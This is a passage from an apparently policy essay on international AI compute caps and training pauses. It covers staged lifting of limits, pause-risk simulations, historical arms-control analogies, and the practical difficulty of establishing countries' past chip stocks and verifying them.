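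Governments could reduce the jump by lifting the limit in stages. If they let the largest permitted training run grow tenfold each year after the five-year halt, while compute continued to grow 2.6-fold, the limit would catch up with the hardware in about three and a half years. Critics doubt that governments would keep to the schedule, particularly if the halt ended because one country had broken the agreement.

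In Gan's simulations, the benefit of a pause depends heavily on safety research. A two-year mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, even though compute accumulates throughout, if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. If it doesn't, the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 79%. Both results assume that safety research is as productive during a pause as at any other time. If that research depends on studying stronger models, as the critics argue, the pause would achieve less.

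Past cases do little to settle the question. Both superpowers tested nuclear weapons heavily after the 1958 moratorium collapsed. Laboratories had probably wanted to run some of these tests during the halt, but the Berlin crisis had also made relations much worse. American shipyards built aircraft carriers very quickly after the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s expired, but the Second World War is enough to explain that.

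### Counting the chips of an earlier year

Compute grows too fast for governments to base a cap on a past year's level, as the CFC limits did. If the freeze in the example used each country's stock from a year earlier, the leader would have to switch off three-quarters of its chips, going from 400 units to 100.

Governments could set the total separately and use the earlier year only to divide it. If they agreed on a total of 480 units and divided it in proportion to their original holdings of 100 and 20, the leader would get 400 and the follower 80. A follower that had rushed to 110 would have to switch off 30 units, so it would have had no reason to build them unless it expected the agreement to collapse.

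Public records of how much compute companies owned are fairly good for the largest American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its data start in 2022, are weaker before 2023, and don't include a complete breakdown of the other owners. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how Epoch AI reconstructs past sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Governments could require manufacturers to hand over their sales records, which would probably be more accurate.

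Sales records may not show where the chips are now. By September 2026, Epoch AI's public survey of data centres covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Outsiders can assess some Chinese sites too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. A survey like this can show that a country has declared too few chips, but it can't show that the country has no others.

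China's past stock of chips would be especially hard to establish. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate where chips are, but customs data miss smuggled goods and Huawei's sales do not appear in Nvidia's records. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a know-your-customer scheme, or similar, to find out how China uses computing power. Such a scheme would help more with future baselines than with old ones, because sellers may never have collected the necessary information about earlier sales.

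Negotiators would also have to decide which country each chip counts toward. OpenAI rents most of the chips it uses, and Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia. A rule could assign these chips to the owner's country, the user's country or the country where they are located, and each choice would produce different national shares. The shares would also depend on the unit of measurement. Epoch AI cautions that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect how they perform in practice. If it overstates their performance, a baseline based on rated speed would give China a larger share than one based on actual performance.

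Large errors in the records could cancel the benefit of using a past date. Suppose records show only that the follower had between 15 and 25 units when the leader had 100. The original ratio could then be anywhere from 4 to 6.7, a wider range than the change from 5 to 3.6 that the follower achieved by rushing. The two governments would probably bargain over the number, as Washington and Moscow did over Soviet submarines in 1972.

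Barnett judges that tracking the production of new chips is considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, because so few factories make them. Governments could therefore halt deliveries while they negotiated, and inspect the factories to check that the halt was working. But China would have to admit inspectors to its own factories, and it might see the halt as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

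A limit on training needs a different cut-off. Governments could ban companies from selling access to any model that exceeds the ceiling and finished training after the announcement. A company would then have little commercial reason to rush a training run, although it might still use the model for its own research. The rule would work less well against a government that wanted the model for military or intelligence use, since it could run the model in secret without selling access.
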